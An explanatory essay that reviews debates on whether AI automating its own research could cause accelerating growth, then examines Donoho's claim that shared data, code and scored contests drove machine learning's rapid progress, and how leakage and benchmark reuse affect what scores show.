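In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and a co-author reply to critics of the hypothesis. They separate a weak version from a strong one and argue that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible. Their model doesn't require AI to become more intelligent than humans, because the number of AI systems doing research grows in proportion to the computing power and efficiency available.

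One objection is that a thousand copies of the same model aren't like a thousand colleagues, who bring different training and ideas. A possible reply is that a company hiring a thousand more engineers has to accept less and less talented people, whereas it could copy its best model. Both points seem right, so copies could be worth more or less than the same number of new hires. Ho and Whitfill add that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, more capable models would add more to research than a count of researchers implies.

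### How well anyone knows r

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, summarise Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's findings as imperfect and mixed evidence that r could be above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. But Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, say that their own study and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Agreement between these papers therefore adds little evidence.

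Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, and output by how much less computing power a model needed to reach the same performance. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The interval was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

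Another estimate measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two thirds gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Changing what counts as research effort is therefore enough to move r from one side of the threshold to the other.

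Both methods could be off in either direction. Language model research draws on ideas from other fields, and OpenAI draws on work from universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly, so counting that effort would raise r. But companies were also scaling up their computers throughout the period, and some improvements in method help only in very large models. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may therefore have depended on bigger computers, and r would be lower if those stopped growing. Most estimates also use training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a trained model runs.

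### Computing power, experiments and time

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. When Ho and Whitfill assume that research effort depends on both researchers and computing, with computing given a weight of two thirds, a loop that multiplies only researchers loses two thirds of its strength. Its r falls from a range of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63.

The penalty is smaller if researchers can make up for a lack of computing by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise the amount of computing per worker when the wage rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, a loop needs only a + b > 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth then accelerates only if b is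 above 1, which would make progress accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

They estimated σ in two ways from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they compared researchers with raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so each could easily replace the other. When they instead assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Raw computing had become cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models had grown so fast that an experiment at their scale had become more expensive.

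Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so experiments per worker vary only with the number of workers. The assumed ratio also looks wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The error doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

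Researchers might avoid the problem by learning from smaller experiments. They already use small models to predict the performance of large ones, and AI might improve these predictions. Even if there is a real limit, research could speed up a lot before reaching it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that if σ is about 0.83, a common setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. If σ were zero, there would be no speed-up.

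Training takes time as well as computers, and the largest runs can last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress is ten times as fast after 17 months, so a three-month run would then span two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Laboratories could get around this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or shortening training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

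Some parts of the work may also have little room for improvement. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and the other process now accounts for nearly all of it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress starts strongly, then stalls unless AI speeds up the remaining part too.

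### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one rough test. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Using the past relationship between scores and computing, and assuming r is 1, they calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

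Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and over the same period the company's models gained about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues write that the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so on this calculation the loop had not reached the threshold.

But the 9% is an average over those 16 points, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, enough for the loop to pass the threshold. So the 9% is decent evidence that acceleration wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but weak evidence about the latest models.

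### Research that is hard to score

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open language model Tülu 3, objects that AI research is less orderly than these models assume. His *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, responds to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI makes research first twice as fast and eventually far more than 100 times as fast. He thinks such a speedup would require research to depend mainly on writing code and using computers efficiently. In his experience, it depends more on examining data, building intuition and taking expensive gambles. His team on Tülu 3 found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily raising a score.

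AI systems are good at rapid trial and error when there is a clear score to improve. Lambert doubts that this kind of work would have led anyone to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model much larger than its predecessors. He also doubts that companies would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power for research when the companies need it for improvements they already understand.

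A defence of *AI 2027* accepts that coding isn't the whole of research. It estimates that once AI could do all the coding, people working without AI's help would need perhaps five more years to automate the rest, and that AI coders would shorten that time. This is a guess, but it makes the obstacle Lambert describes look more like a delay than a permanent barrier. There is also newer evidence on judgment from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that in April 2026 an Anthropic model beat human researchers 64% of the time in a test of research decisions, compared with 50% for models from 2025. However, the test measured how well models choose between options, while Lambert's examples are about coming up with the idea.

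### An isolated laboratory

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that if a laboratory got its AI to improve itself rapidly, the AI would mostly get better at the laboratory's own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Models learn what they can practise, and for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. The internet has plenty of writing about running a company or designing military drones, but few step-by-step records of people doing those things and the results they got.

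Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the program. But even tests of code can mislead. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A laboratory working on something harder to check would be even less able to tell whether its new model was better.

One reply is that future models will learn from much less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doesn't think a laboratory can simulate all the data it lacks. Customers and voters reveal their preferences only by choosing, so a company has to offer customers a product to find out whether they will choose it.

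Chan and colleagues partly agree. They expect fast progress where a model can test its attempts immediately, as in mathematics and programming, and slower progress in fields such as biology that rely on real-world experiments. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones. They also allow that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning, which would then spread to other work.

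That possibility is the weakest point in Reed's case. He replies that a laboratory can't judge a general way of learning without a wide range of real problems to try it on. But real laboratories have many customers, some of whom share data. His argument is still a good reason to expect broad abilities to arrive more slowly than a model of AI research alone implies, and he doesn't claim they will never arrive.

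### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that even when methods improve quickly, adoption takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes can be dangerous. One of their examples is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

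So far, surveys of businesses fit this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Slow adoption elsewhere need not slow the feedback loop, however, because AI companies can use a new model for their own research before they release it. Yudkowsky's prediction of ordinary economic growth until the end relied on the same gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what the economy does with it.

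The loop still depends partly on adoption, because laboratories need money for computers. At present they get most of it from investors who expect large future revenues. If adoption stays slow for long enough, those investors may lose patience, and the loop could run short of computing power. Local opposition to data centres can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 projects in the United States that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

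Slow adoption could also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

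## The argument that shared data, code and contests explain the speed

Donoho's explanation doesn't need an AI that can do research. In his account people did the work, and they got faster because each of them could start from everyone else's latest result. Donoho's argument rests on four premises:

1. During the 2010s, machine learning researchers became able to share data, share code and compete on scored problems with almost no effort.
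2. Their field then advanced unusually fast, while fields that lacked one of these practices advanced more slowly.
3. The practices caused the difference.
4. The inventions that usually get the credit, deep learning above all, were replaceable.

He concludes that other fields can speed up in the same way. He is much more convincing on how sharing helps than on whether it mattered more than everything else that changed in the same decade.

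### What each practice requires

Donoho thinks anyone should be able to download a complete dataset immediately, without asking permission, using one line of code. They should also be able to rerun the entire analysis exactly. Publishing the program isn't always enough for that, because it depends on particular versions of other programs and can crash or give a different answer on someone else's machine. Researchers now get around this with containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Containers matured long after programmers began sharing source code, which is one reason Donoho thinks open-source software alone couldn't have produced the change.

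Code that runs also contains the decisions that an article leaves out. In *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023), Gelman describes a statistical method as steps that others can follow, though they may still have to choose settings or use their judgement. Under the older standard of reproducibility, authors shared some of their code and data and described the rest. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps. If the attempt failed, it was hard to know whether the original result or the copy was wrong. Donoho recalls that experienced researchers therefore distrusted nearly everyone's results but their own.

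A challenge problem reduces a research contribution to roughly one number, so other researchers know exactly what to reproduce and beat. Donoho says he would have predicted as early as 1995 that data and code sharing would mature, but the power of contests surprised him.

His description fits academic machine learning fairly well, but with large exceptions. Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the sixteen discussants, complained in 2025 that the big machine learning conferences still didn't require open code, data and models, because companies always had some reason not to release theirs. The first premise is therefore true of a large community within the field, but not of all of it.

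### Fields with one practice missing

To show that all three practices are necessary, Donoho goes through cases with only two. In exploratory data analysis, a researcher looks for patterns in a public dataset and publishes the scripts. Anyone can rerun them, but nobody has a score to beat, so the work doesn't draw many researchers to one problem. He says he came to believe all three are necessary despite his own inclinations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US Senate committee in September 2023 that sharing code and data had been crucial to AI's rapid advances. Donoho agrees but thinks those two practices alone wouldn't have been enough.

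The Netflix Prize had data and a contest but no general sharing of code. Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of how its customers would rate films, and a team won the prize in 2009. During such a contest, competitors can see that a rival has a better score but not how the rival achieved it. Donoho adds that when scores are very close, the winning entry may be a set of random adjustments that happened to score best. Nobody else can check whether this is the case without the code.

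In some clinical research, researchers publish the algorithm, the task and the results, but only a few people with the right credentials can see the patients' records. If another hospital tries the algorithm on its own patients and it does worse, the algorithm may be bad or the patients may be different. Donoho estimates that clinical medicine produces about a million publications a year, but he thinks it lacks results that the next researcher can pick up and improve.

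These are real obstacles, but he gives no measured rates of progress for any of the fields. Clinical research is also slow for other reasons, such as the years it takes to learn whether patients recover. And people tend to set up contests for tasks that are easy to score, like labelling photographs. Easy scoring probably speeds up progress whether or not anyone shares code. A fairer comparison would check whether progress in several fields sped up when each one added its missing practice.

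Some of Donoho's own examples suggest that shared data and contests can be enough without shared code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran contests in biometrics, the identification of people from traits such as faces and fingerprints. Some DARPA contests let competitors keep their code secret, and Donoho lists the biometric ones with the Netflix Prize as cases where the lack of shared code blocks progress. Yet in a footnote he credits contests with improving the recognition of faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text from poor to human level over several decades. If secrecy was common in those contests, it may have slowed progress, but it clearly didn't stop it.

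Covid vaccines are an example of fast progress without a contest. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in mid-January 2020, virologists around the world were analysing it within days, and they very soon had vaccine candidates. Donoho credits shared data and shared code. The developers hardly needed a leaderboard to agree on what they were trying to make. An emergency, like a contest, seems to be a way of getting many people to work on the same target.

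### One result in a research exchange

Suppose a team trains a program to identify birds in photographs, and it gets 80.0% of a public test set right. The team posts the code, the trained program and the score. A researcher on another continent runs the team's training script and gets 79.9%, a small difference caused by randomness in training. She now knows the result is real and has a working copy on her own machine, though she may not understand all of it.

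She then makes one change, cropping each photograph around the bird before the program sees it, and the score rises to 81.2%. She uploads her version, which takes first place on the leaderboard. A third group has been working on a better way to combine the answers of several programs. It adds her cropping step to its method and reaches 82.0%. Nobody had to repeat the earlier work by hand, and the first team can now adopt both improvements.

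Donoho calls a community that works like this a frictionless research exchange. He writes that it produces a shared judgement about which methods work, much as a financial exchange produces prices. Scores alone can't provide that judgement, because they depend partly on luck. If the test has 10,000 photographs and a program's true accuracy is 81%, luck in the choice of photographs typically moves its score by about 0.4 percentage points. Among a hundred equally good programs with independent errors, the luckiest would score about one point too high. The real effect is smaller because similar programs make many of the same mistakes. Other researchers have to try a winning method on different data to find out whether the gain was luck.

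Faster reruns are only part of the benefit. Suppose reproducing a result used to take 30 days and testing a new idea on it took 7. If reproduction takes no time, the whole cycle becomes about five times as fast, and its speed then depends on how long the experiments take. Donoho therefore also argues that more people can make a meaningful contribution when they don't have to build everything first, and that they try harder when they trust what others report.

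Recht compares the process to distributed optimization, in which many computers search for the best solution to one problem and share what they find. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 teams each try one change a month, and one change in a hundred helps. A team working alone would find an improvement about every eight years. If all the teams share, each gets five improvements a month. Many of those improvements won't combine and teams will duplicate one another's work, so the real advantage is well below 500-fold, but it could still be very large.

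In 2025 Recht went further and called the culture of frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning. Much of his case is against classical statistics, such as significance tests and error bars. He argues that it gave machine learning researchers bad advice, and that they would never have built anything if they had followed it. In his view, readers don't need ninety pages of checks when they can run the code and decide for themselves. That may well be right, but it shows only that sharing did more for the field than significance tests did, not that it did more than faster computers. Recht himself wishes more people would study why the practice works so well.

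### What a shared search leaves out

If everyone starts from the current best entry, most will explore ideas close to it. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to trace how benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning. They think the field became a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger models. They say this concentration brought incredible achievements but also kept AI from overcoming long-standing problems, including models that nobody can explain and the energy they use.

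Donoho sees some of this too. He thinks researchers neglect methods based on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, partly because the shared code for deep learning is more polished. He finds tree methods more sensible for many datasets that are ordinary tables. He also complains that researchers get little credit for a method that does about as well as the leading one with far fewer resources.

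Donoho's example of rapid adoption, the gene-analysis package Seurat, has the same weakness. He thinks it spread because it was easy to use and made attractive plots, almost regardless of anything else, and his account includes no scored contest. Seurat may also have been the best package available, but its popularity isn't evidence of that. An exchange can lead a field to agree quickly on a method that isn't the right one.

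Researchers can also neglect older work. In a Stanford computer science class in 2023, the first reading was a statistics article from about twenty years earlier that had more or less founded the subject. The students disliked it. They couldn't tell whether its theoretical model described any real data, and they didn't know how to tweak it. Donoho, who heard this from one of his doctoral students, worries that new researchers will at first not want to learn such mathematics and later be unable to. *Data Science* (2025) warns of a complete split between computation and theory, and proposes measuring how many discoveries are useful rather than redundant or incremental.

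### Contests before deep learning

Contests are much older than deep learning. Donoho's earliest example, taken from Recht and Moritz Hardt, is the engineer Bill Highleyman, who collected handwritten characters in the late 1950s and shared them with other researchers. Some of these researchers were in effect competing to recognise the characters, though nobody had organised a contest.

For decades afterwards, a data "challenge" could have almost any goal, and no formula determined the winner. Entrants might try to understand the data, find an interesting way of looking at them, or change people's ideas about what one could do with them. Donoho gathered a dataset by hand for one such challenge at a statistics conference in 1983.

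In the mid-1980s, researchers in language processing and biometrics narrowed the idea to contests in which organisers fixed the scoring rule in advance and ranked the entries by it. DARPA paid for many of these contests through the 1980s and 1990s, often by funding NIST, the US standards agency, to collect the data and run them. Some winners received further research contracts. Mark Liberman, a language researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the contests common tasks, a term that also covers contests that don't require prediction. According to Donoho, Liberman has made clear that people found even the early contests absorbing. They would adjust a model, submit it, look at the score and start again, and performance improved much faster than before.

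Code sharing developed separately. In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set a goal that anyone should be able to reproduce his group's results with the software on a CD-ROM. He recalled that some people thought the group were "braggarts, liars, or crazy", and he admitted that it had been harder than it seemed. According to Donoho, researchers combined the practices after 2007, when smartphones and cloud computing led companies to build worldwide services for storing data and running software. Researchers could use these services for data, code and leaderboards.

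This history supports the claim that the research practices didn't come from deep learning or from today's AI companies. But scored contests had also been running for about 25 years before the sharp improvement of the 2010s. Donoho answers that the friction nearly vanished only in the last decade. However, the services that removed the friction also supplied computing power. By his estimate, the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began. Sharing and computing grew together, partly for the same reason, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

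Since 1994 the organisers of the CASP protein contests have given competitors the sequence of a protein, meaning the order of its building blocks, and asked them to predict its three-dimensional shape. Donoho says CASP followed all three practices rigorously for three decades and gradually improved. He says performance jumped markedly when machine learning brought new ideas and energy, and that the company DeepMind won with overwhelming computing resources. So the three practices were in place for many years before the rupture, which came with new methods and more computing.

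Donoho could reply that sharing data and code was much more cumbersome in 1994 than it is now, and that the machine learning ideas came out of another field's research exchange. Both replies are reasonable, but they make shared data, code and contests one of several conditions for fast progress. That is a weaker claim than Recht's and some of Donoho's own.

Donoho could also say that a field needs more than tools and rules. He already argued in his 2023 article that sharing code and data alone won't set off rapid progress unless a whole community cares about beating the latest result. According to a reader whose criticism appears under *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, he returned to the social side of data science in his 2024 rejoinder. The point is sensible, and it explains why a dataset and a leaderboard can sit unused. But it also makes the theory harder to test,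 because if a field has all three practices and still progresses slowly, a defender can always say that its community wasn't engaged enough. To avoid that, somebody would have to measure engagement before seeing how fast the field moves, for example by counting how many groups rerun each new result within a month.

### Could another method have replaced deep learning?

Donoho compares deep learning to a film star whom one can admire in a part while believing that another actor might have been just as impressive. His cautious claim is that data science "could still have produced many striking improvements" without deep learning. He also makes the stronger claim that the script would have been the same with different stars. The earlier contests give the cautious claim some support, because face and voice recognition improved a great deal with older methods.

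The bolder version of the argument requires that another design could plausibly have taken the place of the one that succeeded. In 2012 a deep learning program called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest, and the field's money and attention moved to deep learning. Donoho cites 2020 work by John Zarka and colleagues as evidence that a more mathematically coherent and far cheaper design could have delivered the same improvement. He suggests that if somebody had entered that design in 2012, the investment might have gone to methods built on it instead.

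But Zarka and his colleagues worked eight years after AlexNet and could draw on what the field had learned since. They also called their method a "deep network", so it looks more like a relative of deep learning than a replacement for it. Equalling AlexNet is also only the first step, because a real substitute would have had to keep improving for another ten years and then work on language, games and proteins too.

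When Donoho argues against Rich Sutton, whose essay credits progress to computing power, his example of an idea that was hard to replace is the Fast Fourier Transform, a 1960s method for breaking a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with n points, it takes a number of steps proportional to n log n instead of n², which is roughly 50,000 times fewer for a million points. He says many advances of the following decades would never have come so soon "without this one idea". If one method could matter so much to communications, deep learning could have mattered just as much to AI.

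Deep learning may also have suited contests unusually well. In remarks reprinted in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, Jessica Hullman suggests that models are likely to improve fast when researchers can build a chosen measure of success directly into the training. The program then adjusts itself to improve its score. With methods that can't do this, people have to look for the improvements themselves. Contests and deep learning may therefore have multiplied each other's effect, and if so, there is no clean way to divide the credit between them.

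The statistician Peter Rousseeuw titled his comment on Donoho's article "An Alternate History for Machine Learning?", and that question is still open. Nobody can rerun the 2010s, but researchers could give an older method today's data and computers, then spend a fixed number of working hours improving it and the same number improving an early neural network. If both improved at a similar rate, Donoho's claim would be much more plausible. Researchers could also look at contests that kept the same rules before and after neural networks arrived. If progress sped up only when they arrived, the method mattered. CASP seems to fit that pattern, though the computing budget changed along with the method.

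### Whether other fields can copy it

Donoho predicts that fields which adopt these practices will accelerate, that funding and talent will follow, and that the rest may become backwaters. Several discussants, including Barba, were less sure that the approach was ready for use in other fields. Juliana Freire asked in her title whether it could "Scale Beyond Machine Learning". Gavish was more supportive, but he was Donoho's collaborator and so not an independent judge.

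Other fields are trying this approach. Donoho describes Benchopt, a project that ranks optimization algorithms by speed and accuracy instead of by predictions, and a contest for chemists to reconstruct measurements of molecules from incomplete data. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* applies his idea to neuroscience and expresses hope that AI models will bring advances there like those in protein structure. These projects show that organisers can set up contests in many subjects, but most are too recent or too small to show whether those subjects then progress faster.

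A social science contest had more sobering results. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how children's lives would turn out from data about their families. Liu and Salganik's *Successes and struggles with computational reproducibility* describes an effort to make the results of 12 papers from the project reproducible. It reports that reproducibility is still difficult to achieve in practice, although most people agree it is important. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model, and a contest can't create progress if the data contain little information about the answer.

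Causal questions pose another difficulty, which Keyon Vafa raised in a comment titled "Is Causal Inference Compatible With Frictionless Reproducibility?" Contest organisers need correct answers to score entries against. If the task is to predict whether a patient will recover, they can wait and see. But to score claims about whether a drug made her recover, they would have to know what happened to her both with and without the drug, and nobody can observe both.

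One way around this is to use simulated patients. Stephen Ruberg, who wrote a comment on the article called "Analytics Challenges and Their Challenges", ran a contest with colleagues on finding groups of patients in drug trials, using artificial data for which the organisers knew the right answer. More than 100 competitors took part, for a first prize of $30,000, with support from the drug company Eli Lilly. Donoho offers this as proof that contests can go beyond ordinary prediction. The solution is clever, but the best method on simulated patients will be the best on real ones only if the simulation is realistic, which the contest can't test.

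### When a result reruns perfectly and is still wrong

Donoho says that in a field that follows his model completely, researchers report only what a specific workflow does on a specific public dataset, according to a specific measure, using public code. He admits that this agenda is extremely limited, but he says the research literature becomes a record of what computers actually did and is "simply, true".

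Outside the contests, though, people mostly care about a workflow's score as a guide to how it will perform in real use. Doctors, for example, want to know how a program will do on their next patient. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected evidence on how often scores mislead because of leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. A model trained on the test cases, for instance, will look much better than it is.

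Kapoor and Narayanan found 41 papers, from 30 fields, that had uncovered such errors, which affected 648 studies. Twenty of those papers give both the number of studies they examined and the number with problems. Their combined total is 560 out of 1,014, or 55%. A review of legal research alone found problems in 156 of 171. The list includes only reviews that found something wrong, and some studies may appear in more than one, so 55% isn't an estimate for science as a whole. It is still far too high for a few careless people to explain, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't blame carelessness. Narayanan says he has made such errors himself several times.

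The survey deliberately leaves out modelling contests and covers scientists who used machine learning to support a claim about the world. Many of them had borrowed the methods without the contests, so the survey's findings don't necessarily count against using Donoho's model in other fields. Fourteen of the 41 entries in Kapoor and Narayanan's list involve studies with no proper split between training data and test data. A contest organiser who kept the test answers hidden would have prevented most of those errors, which fits Donoho's view that a field needs all three practices.

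Hiding the test answers doesn't help when the dataset itself is flawed. A variable may give the outcome away. For example, data meant for predicting who has a disease may include prescriptions for its standard treatment. Or the test cases may come from a different population than the one the claim is about. In a contest on such data, the competitors who exploited the flaw would win, and everyone who reran their code would get the same misleading score. Columns without meaningful names make this worse, because a competitor who doesn't know what a column means can't notice that it gives the answer away. The reader who criticised Donoho under *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* had entered contests on Kaggle, a competition website, and complained that the columns sometimes had labels like Var1 to Var400.

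Kapoor and Narayanan also checked research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals claimed that complex machine learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old standard method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantively better. Nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. Sharing let outsiders review the code closely and fix the mistakes.

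Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reject the narrow definition of reproducibility, under which a result passes if the original code and data give the same numbers again. A result caused by a bug would also pass this test. Bin Yu, another discussant, has long asked for more. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) want researchers to check whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes to the data, the model and the analyst's judgements. If one careful analyst drops incomplete records, another fills in the gaps, and they reach opposite conclusions, neither conclusion is safe, even if both analyses are easy to rerun. Shared code makes such checks much easier, but researchers still have to think of the alternatives to test.

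Language models create a conflict between sharing data and running contests. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a public test set can easily end up in the training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. It recommends contests in which independent teams all compete during the same limited period. This keeps leaks from inflating the scores, but organisers have to hold back test data that they would share under Donoho's model. If they publish the data afterwards so that others can reproduce the results, they can't safely reuse the test on the next generation of models.

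## What benchmark scores show about the pace of progress

For most of the 2010s, researchers in image recognition tested model after model on the same public photographs, with the right answers freely available. Statistics textbooks warn against this because a test shows how a model will do on new cases only if nobody used the test cases to build it. Every time researchers adjust a model in response to its score, a little information about the test leaks into the model.

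Donoho's account and the singularity account both depend on higher scores reflecting greater ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people think it measures.

### What repeated use does to a test

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of answers chosen by coin flip. Each set scores close to 50%. She reverses all the answers in the sets that scored below 50%, then submits the majority answer to each question across the 1,000 sets. This entry will score about 60% because she has learned some of the answers from the earlier scores, but she would still get only half of any new questions right.

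Scores become less reliable when researchers use old ones to choose the next entry. If researchers fixed a million models in advance and tested them all on 50,000 randomly chosen photographs, there would be a 95% chance that every score was within about 1.3 percentage points of that model's true accuracy. Real research falls between this case and the coin flipper's, because researchers react to scores, but less ruthlessly than the coin flipper does.

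To measure the damage in practice, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test for ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark that AlexNet made famous (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, with a similar range of upload dates. They then paid online workers to select the photographs that matched each label, using the original instructions and layout. The final set had 10,000 photographs, enough to keep ordinary sampling error to about one percentage point.

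Every model did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each of four models labelled correctly on the first attempt.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

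Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. The ranking also barely changed, with AlexNet 64th on both tests and PNASNet moving from first to third. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images that researchers had probably tuned to even more heavily.

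The researchers thought the new photographs were slightly harder for the models. To check, they built two more tests from the same pool, choosing images that more of the workers had matched to the label. On the test with the images chosen by the most workers, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs could therefore change the average score by 14 points, roughly the full range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

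Logan Engstrom and colleagues later traced most of the drop to a subtle bias in how Recht's team had matched the two tests. The team had used a small sample of workers to estimate how often workers would choose each photograph, so some photographs looked easier than they were. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the nearly 12-point drop unexplained.

The progress on ImageNet was therefore mostly real, even though a score of 83% was a poor guide to how a model would do elsewhere. This partly answers Jessica Hullman's worry that the field's success might be fitted to its standard benchmarks. Claims of "human-level" performance are still shaky, because they depend on the exact score. Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out that tuning had made every model lose about the same number of points, but an equal loss wouldn't change the pace of progress.

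### Why steady gains can look sudden

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero at arithmetic over a wide range of sizes, then did far better once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

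Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of sudden improvement in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, came from two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model ranked the right option first. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, scores improved steadily instead of suddenly. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

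Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each step has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 13 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |

The success rate per step rises by a tenth, while the success rate for the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. A small test exaggerates the jump. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero and appearing to have no ability.

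But the sudden improvement is real to someone who wants the whole task done. If she can check the result easily, a model that needs 194 attempts is probably useless and one that needs two is worth having. Wei made a similar reply to the mirage argument, saying that for many tasks people care whether the answer is right, not how close it came.

Other researchers doubted that scoring rules explain every sudden gain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. So the mirage argument explains many sudden gains, but it doesn't prove that all abilities grow smoothly.

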